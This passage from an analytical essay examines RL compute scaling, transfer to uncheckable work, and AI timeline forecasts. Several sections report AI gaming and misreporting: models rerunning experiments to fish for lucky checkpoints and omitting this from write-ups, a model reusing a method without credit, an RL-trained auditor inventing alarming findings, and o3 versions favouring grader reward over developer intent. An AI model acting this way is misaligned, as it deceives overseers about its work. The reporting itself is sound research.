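For example, suppose a model starts at a 20% success rate, with a ceiling of 60% and a B of 2. At C_mid it succeeds 40% of the time. Three times as much compute brings it to 56%, and ten times as much to 59.6%. Someone who looked only at the middle of the curve would see steady gains and might not notice how soon they would level off. Shen and colleagues' straight-line law for RL in chess approximates this middle part, since most of their runs were too short to reach a ceiling.

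For their longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and predicted the next 50,000. The fit gave a ceiling of 64.5%, and the success rate leveled off near 65%. A power law, the usual formula for pretraining, gave a ceiling of 100% from the same data. Khatri and colleagues also fitted the first 16,000 GPU-hours of a run with a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, and correctly predicted its progress up to 45,000. These are good predictions, but they reach only two or three times the compute used for the fit, while a forecast of full automation has to extrapolate by several factors of ten.

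The performance ceiling depended on the training method. "The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs" compared its own recipe, ScaleRL, with recipes based on those of DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and MiniMax, and ScaleRL had the highest ceiling, at 61%. In one early experiment, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Larger batches and longer answers also raised it, though both slowed progress at first. A developer who chose a method from short trials could therefore pick the one that ends up worse. Many other popular adjustments changed how quickly the model approached the ceiling but had little effect on its height.

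Some of these ceilings seem to come from faults in the training method, which engineers can fix. When Khatri and colleagues removed single components from the finished recipe, the ceiling usually stayed about the same, even when that component was the change in precision that had helped so much before. Other ceilings may reflect what the model can learn. Scout reached a much higher ceiling than the 8-billion-parameter model and overtook the smaller model with a sixth of the RL compute.

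The ScaleRL results look very different from Ord's. In one set of comparisons, ScaleRL had a B of about 2, which means that going from 20% to 80% of the possible gain takes only four times as much compute. Ord's factor of 10,000 corresponds to a B of 0.3, if the score can go from zero to 100%. Epoch AI cites the same experiments for the narrower point that ScaleRL's slope is more than twice that of the older method GRPO, which would be enough to cancel the disadvantage Ord found.

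The two measurements can both be right. Khatri and colleagues kept the model and the problems fixed, so their curve rises quickly and then levels off. OpenAI's line covers four orders of magnitude and two models, and its engineers could have added harder tasks or allowed longer answers along the way. A long, shallow trend may be made of several short, steep curves, each beginning when developers change something other than compute. If so, the cost of continuing the trend includes new tasks and methods as well as chips.

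### Experiments on games and mathematics

The most careful test of long-range prediction comes from game-playing systems. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained agents from scratch on two games, Starpilot and Craftax. They fitted scaling laws to runs of up to 10^17 FLOP and used them to predict the results of runs 10 and 100 times as large.

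Average game scores rose too unevenly to predict, so they rated the agents with Elo, the system used for chess players. Any two agents played the same set of levels, and the higher score on a level counted as a win. The best rating rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

Elo = a + d × log10(C)

The slope d was 241 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax, so an agent with ten times its predecessor's compute would be expected to win nearly 80% of levels against it. At 10^18 FLOP, the predicted win rates were off by about six percentage points. At 10^19, they were about 11 points too high in both games, so progress had fallen behind the trend. In Craftax, the last tenfold increase added only about 98 Elo points, less than half the predicted gain. This shortfall could be noise or an early sign of a ceiling.

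In Craftax, the agents first learned to fight enemies and then found that entering a dungeon earned more reward. As they learned to enter it, they stopped fighting, and for a while a smaller model did better than a larger one with the same compute. Zheng and colleagues conclude that there may be no single scaling law that holds for every environment. Most jobs also require several skills at once, so RL on real work could run into the same problem.

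Two other studies from 2026 held the budget fixed and asked how best to divide it. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, trained three language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using about 120,000 GPU-hours. They counted compute in rollouts:

C = problems per update × attempts per problem × number of updates

As the compute budget grew, the best number of attempts per problem rose. On easy problems the extra attempts made the model more consistent, and on hard ones they helped it find rare solutions. The number of problems per update mattered much less. But the best number of attempts eventually stopped rising. In one set of runs, the team tried up to 2,048 attempts and found no benefit beyond 512. Cheng and colleagues expect such a limit whenever the base model and the set of problems stay the same. Past that limit, a developer needs new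 problems or a better model to make good use of more compute.

Scoring can also take a lot of compute. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) split the total into compute for generating rollouts, updating the model and judging the results. They trained models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics. When a simple program did the scoring, the 3-billion-parameter model got its best training results with about 72% of the compute going to updates. The best share fell to about 44% when a second language model judged each step of the reasoning, because the judge used part of the compute.

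Final accuracy barely differed, though. The best runs with each kind of scoring answered between 69.8% and 71.4% of 500 test questions correctly, a spread that chance could explain. Wilhelm and Kao don't claim a general rule. Still, work that a program can't check will usually need a judge that uses a lot of compute, so a given amount of RL compute may provide less practice there than in mathematics.

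All of these experiments used far less compute than frontier RL training. The largest game-playing run used 10^19 FLOP, about 1/60,000 of Barnett and colleagues' estimate for DeepSeek-R1's RL. ScaleRL's longest run was much larger. It used newer chips than R1-Zero's RL for about as many GPU-hours, but developers had far exceeded that scale by late 2025. The experiments also cover only games, mathematics and some code, where performance can be scored quickly and reliably. Nobody has published a comparable curve for tasks that take days or need human judgement.

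### How much of the training budget goes to RL

No leading developer appears to have published how compute was split between pretraining and RL for a 2026 model. The clearest older figure, from early 2025, is for R1-Zero, whose RL used 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining.

In July 2025, xAI presented a chart suggesting that Grok 4 had used as much compute for RL as for pretraining. In a podcast that year, Epoch AI researchers Sevilla and Edelman described Grok 4 as Grok 3 with more RL and thought the added RL had taken less compute than Grok 3 itself.

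The unit of measurement may explain some of the disagreement. RL spends much of its time generating text, which uses less of a chip's computing capacity than pretraining does. In its estimates of training costs, Epoch AI assumes that RL achieves 5% to 20% of a chip's maximum speed, compared with 15% to 35% for pretraining. At the midpoints of those ranges, a chip performs half as many FLOP in an hour of RL as in an hour of pretraining. If xAI's chart measured chip time, RL and pretraining could look equal on it even though RL used half as many FLOP.

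OpenAI seems to have been slower to reach that level. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* suggests that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to scale its later stages of training productively, and that market pressure discouraged it from waiting. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next flagship model to use more training compute than GPT-4.5 once OpenAI had worked that out. In November 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not quite spending as much compute on RL as on pretraining but were probably close.

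The strongest claim from 2026 is about Cursor, a smaller company. According to *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), by the marketing firm Digital Applied, Cursor disclosed that it had increased RL 20-fold for its coding model Composer 1.5, and that this took more compute than pretraining the base model. Digital Applied's conclusion that the same is now true at frontier labs in general doesn't follow, because Cursor makes a specialist model for one kind of work and has less reason to pay for broad pretraining. Scale AI's report that RL had grown to more than half of training work is closer to the frontier, but it describes a data supplier's business and doesn't measure compute.

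A reasonable guess is that RL now takes between a quarter and two-thirds of the compute in a leading model's final training run. Anywhere in that range, RL compute has already gone through most of the growth that was possible in 2024 without a large increase in total training compute.

### Why gains from a small base slow down

Let r be RL compute divided by pretraining compute. If a developer makes RL ten times as large and leaves pretraining alone, total compute rises by a factor of

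(1 + 10r) ÷ (1 + r)

The table shows how quickly the required compute grows. The last column assumes the compute for the largest training runs triples each year. Sevilla and Edelman expected this growth to slow from about fivefold a year to between 2.5-fold and threefold once developers stopped making their runs longer.

| RL compute relative to pretraining | Increase in total compute for ten times as much RL | Time needed at threefold growth a year |
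|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 times | 1 month |
| 10% | 1.8 times | 7 months |
| 100% | 5.5 times | 19 months |
| 1,000% | 9.2 times | 2 years |

OpenAI released o3 about seven months after announcing o1, with a tenfold increase in RL compute. At Ord's slope, that increase adds about 16 points on AIME. Once RL compute equals pretraining compute, the next 16 points would take 19 months, and each later gain of that size would take two years. Progress from RL compute would therefore fall to about a third of its former pace, even if the slope stayed the same and scores did not reach a ceiling. Ord estimates that RL compute has already grown about a million-fold while at most doubling the cost of training. Another million-fold increase would raise that cost almost a million-fold.

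Better methods could offset the slowdown. If they made RL three times as efficient each year, effective RL compute would grow about ninefold a year in the later stages, and a tenfold increase would again take about a year. Developers have more reason to look for such methods now that RL is expensive.

Poor returns don't mean that developers should spend little on RL. Suppose Ord's figures are right, so that a GPT generation takes two orders of magnitude of pretraining (P) or six of RL, and suppose the two kinds of gain simply add up:

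gain in generations = log10(P) ÷ 2 + log10(RL) ÷ 6

For any fixed total, the best split gives RL a quarter of the compute, close to the 20% to 28% that Shen and colleagues calculated for chess with a different method. With this split, ten times as much total compute yields two-thirds of a generation, compared with half a generation if the developer adds the compute to pretraining alone. Even on these pessimistic figures, scaling RL as well makes overall progress a third faster.

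That calculation assumes that pretraining and RL improve the same abilities and that pretraining can keep growing. Ord thought that growth had stalled, but SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI has since fixed the problems that held pretraining back. If both assumptions hold, RL's inefficiency is no obstacle to full automation, because a developer can put more compute into pretraining instead.

RL's inefficiency matters for abilities that only RL can teach. Suppose automating the last tasks requires an improvement as large as a GPT generation, all of it from RL, and developers start with equal amounts of RL and pretraining compute. If compute tripled each year, a million-fold increase in RL compute would take about 12 years. The most favourable conversions reduce the required increase to a thousandfold, which would take between five and six years. If RL methods also became three times as efficient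 each year, these delays would shrink to about six years and just under three.

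## Whether training on checkable tasks carries over to other work

Nearly all public measurements of RL come from mathematics, games and code, where a program can score every attempt. Full automation also includes work no program can score, such as designing a brochure, advising a client or choosing which experiment to run next. Either the skills models learn on checkable tasks have to carry over to this work, or developers have to find another way to score it. If neither happens, more RL compute won't bring full automation, however cheap it becomes.

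Models improved quickly in 2026 at much work that only people can judge, so the gains have spread beyond checkable tasks. Models do worst on tasks where they have to decide what is worth doing and whether the result is good.

### Why software and mathematics moved first

SWE-bench, a benchmark made from real problems in open-source software, scores each fix by running tests. Claude Mythos Preview solved 93.9% of the problems, according to *Automating AI Research* (2026), from Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI. Clark considers that effectively the top score, because most benchmarks contain some faulty questions.

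Greenblatt describes trying much larger projects in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. He asked a system of AI agents to write two pieces of software that would take people 3 to 30 person-years to write. With an hour or two of written guidance and some reminders to keep going, the agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. One of the programs came close to beating a commercial product in some respects, though it had bugs and missing features.

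From this and similar demonstrations, he estimated that the time horizon in March 2026 was between a month and several years on easily checked software tasks that needed no new ideas. That was around 20 times as long as the time horizon on METR's own tasks, and he had expected it to be four times as long. His estimate is for 50% reliability, and he thinks the time horizon at 90% is much shorter.

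Greenblatt had underestimated how much it helps when a task is easy to check. Developers can use a test suite to score attempts in RL, and a model can also write and run tests while it works. These tests expose its mistakes, which it can keep correcting until the budget runs out. Poor decisions slow the project but rarely ruin it.

A model's ability to check its own work may matter more than the scoring in training. For some tasks, the developer knows the right answer and can use it in RL, but the model has no way to check its answer while working. Greenblatt thinks models do much worse on these tasks than on tasks they can check themselves, and only somewhat worse still on tasks that are hard for anyone to check. If he is right, a new way to score design or strategy in training would bring only part of the benefit seen in software, unless the model could also use that scoring method while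 working.

The correctness of a mathematical proof doesn't depend on taste. When an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture in geometry in May 2026, mathematicians could check the argument line by line. A program can check proofs written in a formal language, which is how AlphaProof could practise on millions of them. But a proof checker can't determine which conjectures are worth proving.

That kind of judgement was the main obstacle when Greenblatt tried to automate small research projects. He thinks a model's taste improves through pretraining or through RL in the same field, and does not carry over well between fields. He estimates that pretraining improves at perhaps a half to a third of the pace of AI overall. On this view, fields with little RL of their own would improve much more slowly than software has.

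### Freelance projects that people judge

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of paid work that a program can't score. It contains 240 projects that professionals, mostly freelancers on Upwork, had already completed. The projects cover 23 kinds of work, including architecture, game development, product design and video production. Half took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and a few took over 100. The median price was $200.

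An agent receives the client's brief and accompanying files. Trained evaluators compare its work with the professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Evaluators agreed with each other more than 94% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues first tried a detailed checklist for each project, but found that work could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards, especially in design. They also judged grading the work too demanding for the AI systems of 2025, since it can require opening unfamiliar file types and inspecting a 3D model from several sides. A high score on this benchmark is therefore good evidence of ability outside the easily checked fields.

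In October 2025 the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, or about 99 projects, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The same table lists 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for Fable 5.1, the previous model in the series. With 240 projects, chance typically moves a score by about three percentage points, so it can't explain Fable 5.2's 20-point lead over Opus 5.5.

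This result contradicts the strict claim that gains stay in checkable domains. It is less clear why the scores rose. Skills from coding may have carried over, since an agent can build an animation or a 3D scene by writing code. Anthropic may also have trained its models directly on design work, with people or other models as judges. The company calls Fable 5.2 its best model for 3D worlds, hardware components and animation, but has not published what it trained on. A useful experiment would train two copies of a model, one with creative work in its RL and one without, and compare them on the index, but nobody has published one at this scale.

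Either explanation weakens the case for a long delay. The case is weaker if skills carry over, because developers can then automate design without paying for much design training. If they had to train on design directly, they would have to pay for new training for each further kind of work.

The index also leaves out some of the hardest work to train for. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that involve dealing with the client and projects whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. An agent could therefore complete all 240 projects and still be some way from full automation.

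Anthropic gives only a total, so what the remaining projects have in common has to be inferred from other sources. According to figures quoted in a reader's comment on Hong, Burnham and Bye's *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), 45.6% of the failures in 2025 involved work below a professional standard and 35.7% involved incomplete or malformed files. The file problems are easier to solve, because an agent can check that a file opens and that nothing is missing. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) writes that the model's weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors. Most of the remaining failures are probably finished work that a client would reject.

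### Research with and without a score

Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published method in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 GPU-hours and a strong existing method to improve on (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

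On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the gain from SDPO. It also made training much slower, and accounting for that lowers the figure to 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation made a useless method look better. In its working notes, Fable 5 described these repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up barely mentioned them, and Sol's left them out.

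The models had a score to improve, so the lack of one can't explain these results. But each trial required a lot of resources, which ruled out testing thousands of small changes, and the task required a new idea. Those are two of the conditions under which Greenblatt expects models to lose their advantage.

Two newer models had probably seen SDPO in their training data but still didn't match the original result, so a shortage of ideas wasn't the whole problem either. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly rebuilding the method without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but gave up after several disappointing experiments.

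Models are more useful when the target is easy to measure and a person directs the work. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. With Fable 5, they needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that took eight with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compared two models on one task, so it does not measure how much either would speed up research as a whole.

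In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (July 2026) tested agents on research tasks that had no score. They gave each of the central questions from two unpublished papers to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 of credit for using AI models, and access to GPUs. The researchers who had written the papers then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

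The reviewers rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help and had proposed directions much like those of the original researchers. But they dismissed these directions after trying them on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and made no substantial changes to their approach after that. Both finished with more than half of their credit unspent.

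The agents could also consult AI reviewers as they worked. Over dozens of rounds, the reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the objections that the human experts made later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing work. Being able to check the work didn't help much because fixing it meant starting again with a better plan, whereas a programmer can usually fix a failing test with a small change.

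Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software and saw nearly all the same failures. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about the study, they acknowledge being known for a particular position in the debate about self-improving AI and say they recruited collaborators who did not all share it.

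The essay argues that the slowest part of research limits its overall pace. Weak judgement could therefore slow AI research, the area where an RL requirement would delay full automation most.

All the models that attempted whole research projects in these tests predate Fable 5.2, which more than doubled its predecessor's score on the Remote Labor Index. The results may go out of date quickly, although a model that does well on freelance projects with a clear brief may not be good at choosing a research direction.

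### Office work, shops and events

Epoch AI also tried to automate its own staff's work by giving 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, to six models (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). For each task, staff listed requirements, all of which an employee's work would be expected to meet. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

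Hong and colleagues warn that this result does not put AI 65% of the way to automating the work, since the models may have met the easier requirements. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that involve judgement or picking up a style from examples. For example, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even after seeing many examples of Epoch's charts.

In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A check that the experiment ran to completion would have missed the mistake, because noticing it required understanding the purpose of the experiment.

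In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither of these newer models met the standard for employees. But Epoch had already dropped one basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and staff now leave part of that work to AI. Tasks like this can be automated one at a time, well before a model can take over anyone's job.

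Running a business is harder to train for. Profit is easy to measure, but it arrives late, depends on other people and reflects many small decisions. In 2025 Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. It sold some goods below cost, gave discounts to staff who asked for them, and lost money. The same year, the group AI Digest asked several agents to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people. The agents arranged a gathering in a San Francisco park, and 23 people came.

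Developers have since replaced those models, but in July 2026 Wiblin still thought agents had a poor record of running real businesses. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that in November Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to start a profitable business. One tester's trial can't establish how often a model would succeed, and running a shop that has to keep its customers for years would also require the continual learning that Patel thinks models lack.

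### Scoring work that no program can check

RL on language models began with work that programs can't score. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, outlines the method that OpenAI used for InstructGPT in 2022. People compared pairs of answers and chose the better one. OpenAI trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict their choices, and then used its scores for RL. The usual formula for a reward model is

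probability that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the scores it gives to the two answers. If A scores one point higher than B, the model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. The reward model can then score any number of new answers without further help from people.

Paying people to judge every attempt would be slow but perhaps affordable. R1-Zero's training involved about 5.3 million answers. At ten minutes per answer and $30 an hour, human judging would take nearly 900,000 hours and cost about $27 million. If each answer needed an hour from an expert paid $200, it would cost more than $1 billion. Developers therefore prefer to have people write a standard once and let a model apply it, as OpenAI did with the rubrics physicians wrote for health questions.

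A rubric's quality depends on its items, and Mazeika and colleagues' experience shows that checklists can miss a lot. Using rubrics for RL adds the problem of reward hacking.

In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They first scored each investigation separately, trying two methods. One rewarded the auditor according to how concerning its findings were, and the other rewarded it for finding a behaviour that the researchers had planted. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings and to announce conclusions it had not established.

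Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same target, a method that was harder to exploit. They also had to include targets with nothing to find, because otherwise the auditor raised too many false alarms. With those changes, Haiku's audit quality reached 72.7, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Opus 4.6, and it almost never raised a false alarm. The improvement is impressive for work that involves open-ended questioning. But the researchers knew what they had hidden, so the judge had more information than it would have when assessing a business plan or a research proposal.

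Having no standard at all gives much worse results. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, had a model with 2 billion parameters score its own answers from 0 to 9 without any criteria. Over 60 runs, the models drifted in very different directions. Some produced text about having feelings, one produced strings of hyphenated nonsense, and one produced a statement that its answer deserved full marks. This was a toy experiment with a very small model, and the prompts were mostly about the model itself. A stronger model might score sensibly for longer, but the score still needs some connection to the quality of the work.

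### How far training carries over

Rosu and Wang's auditor became better at things it had not been directly trained on. Its investigations became more realistic, although the reward did not measure realism separately, and it also did well on harder targets whose bad behaviour came from training instead of written instructions. These targets still required auditing, though, and the experiment did not test whether training a model to audit makes it better at other work, such as negotiating a contract.

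General habits may carry over more widely than skills. OpenAI found that RL on realistic situations that call for traits such as truthfulness improved a model's behaviour on a wide range of other tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced this with the open model GPT-OSS-20B, using only 100 updates of 512 attempts each. The model's behaviour improved in fields that the training had left out. Samyani and Jozdien found a much weaker effect in two other models, which they attribute to the quality of their training data and to newer models having less room to improve.

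This is real transfer, but it is probably weak evidence about whether expertise transfers. Telling the truth takes much the same behaviour in medicine as in education, and the model could already do it. Choosing which medical study to run requires knowledge and judgement that practice in education wouldn't supply.

*The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) points to a similar division in mathematical reasoning, between a model's ability to produce answers and its ability to decide whether to keep or revise them. On unfamiliar tasks, the models were held back more by poor answers than by poor decisions about them. Similarly, in Kirgis and colleagues' study, the AI reviewers recognised weak research, but the agents couldn't produce anything better.

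Developers may already be using many more than the thousands of environments that Barnett and colleagues had in mind. Lambert estimates that current RL uses about a million, though he may be counting individual tasks. He also thinks RL now generally takes more compute than pretraining. His example is Beam, a model from the start-up Reflection AI. Its pretraining took under four weeks on 6,144 chips and its RL took four weeks on 10,500, so RL used more than 60% of the chip time.

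The rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index is what one would expect if this variety were helping, but abilities remain uneven. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested new models on 206 tasks in 11 fields, including law, finance, biology and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest overall score but did badly at software engineering. If RL mainly built one general skill, the overall leader should also be strong in software engineering, where so much training takes place. Developers' choices about what to train on evidently still make a large difference.

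### What varied training favours

Training on a wide variety of environments discourages narrow tricks, but it may also encourage general habits that a developer doesn't want. If a developer splits a million rollouts evenly among ten environments, a trick that works in only one of them gets 100,000 chances to earn a reward. With 10,000 environments, it gets 100. A habit that helps in every environment gets a million chances in both cases. Such habits include checking one's work, but also working out what the grader rewards.

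Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, gives a mathematical framework for such effects. It breaks down changes in how common a trait is during RL into the training pressures that cause them, so that researchers can measure these pressures instead of arguing from intuition. It predicts, among other things, that more varied training with the same amount of compute favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

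An earlier toy model in *Physics of RL* led to the same hypothesis. In that model, reasoning about reward could come to dominate even if it was very rare at first, as long as the training was varied enough. The rarer it was at first, the more variety was needed, roughly following a power law. A toy model can show that the mechanism is possible, but real training may contain other pressures that outweigh it.

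The difference between general skill and reward-seeking would affect automation mainly in work without a reliable grader. A model that aims to satisfy its grader does good work where the grader can recognise it, but elsewhere it may produce work that only looks good. The inflated write-ups in Epoch's research test fit this description, though Owen and Bye could not tell how much of the inflation came from deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

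Direct tests of reward-seeking have given mixed results. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of o3 from different stages of one RL run and taught each version that its grader would reward one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often chose what the grader would reward. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce the result with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, and found no such effect. Olmo 3 probably had far less RL than o3, and its RL was probably less varied, so this result is compatible with van der Weij and colleagues' prediction. A proper test of that prediction would train copies of the same model on different numbers of environments with the same total compute.

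## How published forecasts have moved since 2023

A forecaster who changes their mind only about how much RL the hardest tasks need should move their date for full automation but not their date for early automation. Several people have published dated forecasts since 2023 and explained why they changed them, so we can check how often this has happened. Cotra's change of view by 2023 comes closest to this pattern. Most later revisions moved near-term and long-term dates in the same direction, usually because coding agents had improved faster or more slowly than the forecaster expected.

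These forecasters all used different milestones from Davidson's, which are 20% and 100% of cognitive tasks. The nearest equivalents to full automation are AI that could do 99% of remote jobs and AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. For early automation, the only forecast available is usually about software engineering. Full automation of AI research, another common milestone, falls between early and full automation.

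### Four, 13 and 40 years

The widest disagreement is in *AI Timelines*, a written dialogue that Habryka, Cotra and colleagues published in November 2023. The participants forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, gave a median of four years (about 2027), Cotra gave 13 (about 2036), and Erdil gave 40 (about 2063).

Kokotajlo and Cotra had once disagreed about horizon length. Cotra's 2020 report gave most of its weight to training on medium or long horizons, while Kokotajlo expected short-horizon training with a little long-horizon training as a "cherry on top". For 100 trillion short predictions in pretraining, he thought 100 million tasks of a million seconds each (about 12 days) would probably be enough. If each prediction counts as one second of experience, the two parts are the same size:

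10^14 predictions × 1 second = 10^8 tasks × 10^6 seconds

The long tasks would therefore double the total, delaying full automation by about seven months at Davidson's average growth rate. Cotra's example mixture, in which 1% of the pieces of experience last a year, adds 5.5 orders of magnitude. Kokotajlo's long tasks are much shorter than a year, and only one example in a million is long.

By the time of the dialogue, Cotra largely agreed with him. She now saw language models trained on short horizons, plus a lot of tinkering, as the default route, which she called the biggest adjustment in her updated timelines. Products built on language models had disappointed her, since 2023 had brought roughly what she had pictured for 2021, yet her date for transformative AI had moved closer. This fits the pattern well, although "cool products" is a vague milestone and she was reconsidering long-horizon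 training in general, not only RL.

The remaining nine-year gap between her forecast and Kokotajlo's had other causes. She thought models were poor at learning from material in their prompts and too easy to fool, and that fixing this would take larger models and more engineering. Kokotajlo's estimate of the compute required was a few orders of magnitude lower than hers. If "a few" means three, this difference accounts for six of the nine years at half an order of magnitude a year.

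Erdil gave a 50% chance that in 30 years he would think Davidson's model had captured most of what mattered. He said that if he had been sure of this, his forecast would have been about the same as Cotra's. His forecast was 27 years later than hers because he thought scaling might not be enough, and in that case he saw no other clear route. Like Patel's forecast, Erdil's would not change much if RL turned out to be cheap.

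### Erdil's halved estimate

In April 2025, *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gave a median of about 20 years until full automation of remote work, with a 30% chance of it within ten. The median date is around 18 years earlier than the date Erdil gave in 2023 for nearly the same milestone. He does not discuss the change, and his argument does not involve a separate RL requirement.

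He argues partly from revenue. He estimates that the world pays about $20 trillion a year in wages for work that people can do remotely. Nvidia's revenue would reach that level in seven or eight years if it kept growing at its recent exponential rate. But he expects growth to slow, as it did for internet companies after 2000. If the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling, the forecast becomes several decades.

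His other calculation concerns the compute needed to run AI workers. In 20 years, he expects a dollar to buy 3 × 10^20 operations. Spending of $10 trillion a year would then provide

3 × 10^20 × 10^13 ÷ (3.15 × 10^7 seconds in a year) ≈ 10^26 operations per second

He estimates a human brain at 10^15 operations per second, so this is about ten times the total for all human brains. RL affects this forecast indirectly. Erdil expected AI to become slower and more expensive as it took on harder work, and he cited reasoning models and agents, which developers train with RL, as cases where this was already happening.

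Later evidence is against that part of the argument. Wiblin cites a Redwood Research analysis of METR's tasks, in which a successful AI attempt continued to cost around 3% as much as human labour as the tasks got longer. Erdil had also seen no reason to expect revenue per chip to rise much before AI automated the economy. Between December 2025 and July 2026, the price of renting an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, rose 50%. This suggests that the work these chips do has become more valuable, although rent is not the same as revenue.

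### Greenblatt's revisions in both directions

At the start of 2025, Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that AI could fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029, and about 50% by the start of 2033. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he lowered these to about 15% and 45%.

RL was one of his main reasons. He had thought a large increase in RL, along with bigger training runs, might bring METR's time horizon to eight hours by GPT-5's release. Developers scaled up RL, but no very large jump followed. The time horizon was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024, and he thought o3 might have caused a one-time bump. He also suspected more RL on the same pretrained model would bring diminishing returns.

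This revision cut Greenblatt's probability for 2029 by two-fifths and his probability for 2033 by only a tenth. The 2029 probability fell more because he expected full automation to come in stages. AI would first have to complete month-long tasks 80% of the time, and he gave that a 25% chance by the start of 2028. He thought automating research engineering would probably take about two more years, and automating the rest of AI research another 3 to 18 months. Slower progress on software delays the first stage and therefore the later ones.

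In early 2026, after a run of coding agents that exceeded his expectations, he revised his forecast in the other direction, raising his chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to perhaps 26%. By "full" he meant that firing all the human researchers would slow progress by only about 5%. Linear interpolation between his 2025 figures gives 26% in mid-2030, so this part of his forecast moved about a year and a half earlier.

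His expectations for software changed more. He expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete half of the software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas but would take people years or decades. He still thought full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 was unlikely, because most of it either requires expensive experiments or depends on judgement.

Redwood Research's account of this revision gives a reason why RL might not close the gap. A deployed AI researcher might use a great deal of computing power on a single project, and Greenblatt thought it would generally not be viable to give every RL attempt the same resources. He added that skills learned in attempts with fewer resources might carry over fairly easily, and that some attempts could use resources worth many times the cost of the rollout. This is close to the argument that RL is a separate bottleneck, but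 he presents it as one difficulty among several and does not estimate the delay.

Greenblatt's median for AI research "parity", when a company would do better to fire all its human researchers than to go back to AI from 2020, was early 2031. Cotra's median for a comparable milestone was early 2030. For AI that could also take over the physical work of making chips and robots, Cotra's median was mid-2032 and Greenblatt's was late 2034, though his version also required AI to be able to fight wars. The gap between the two milestones is about two and a half years for Cotra and nearly four for Greenblatt. The physical work explains some of each gap, so neither gap is an estimate of how long RL would take.

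### Automated coding and top-expert AI

The AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland work, offers the best test because it forecasts an early and a late milestone together. In April 2025 it published the scenario *AI 2027*. Lifland recalled in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's dates were similar to the median Kokotajlo held when they began writing.

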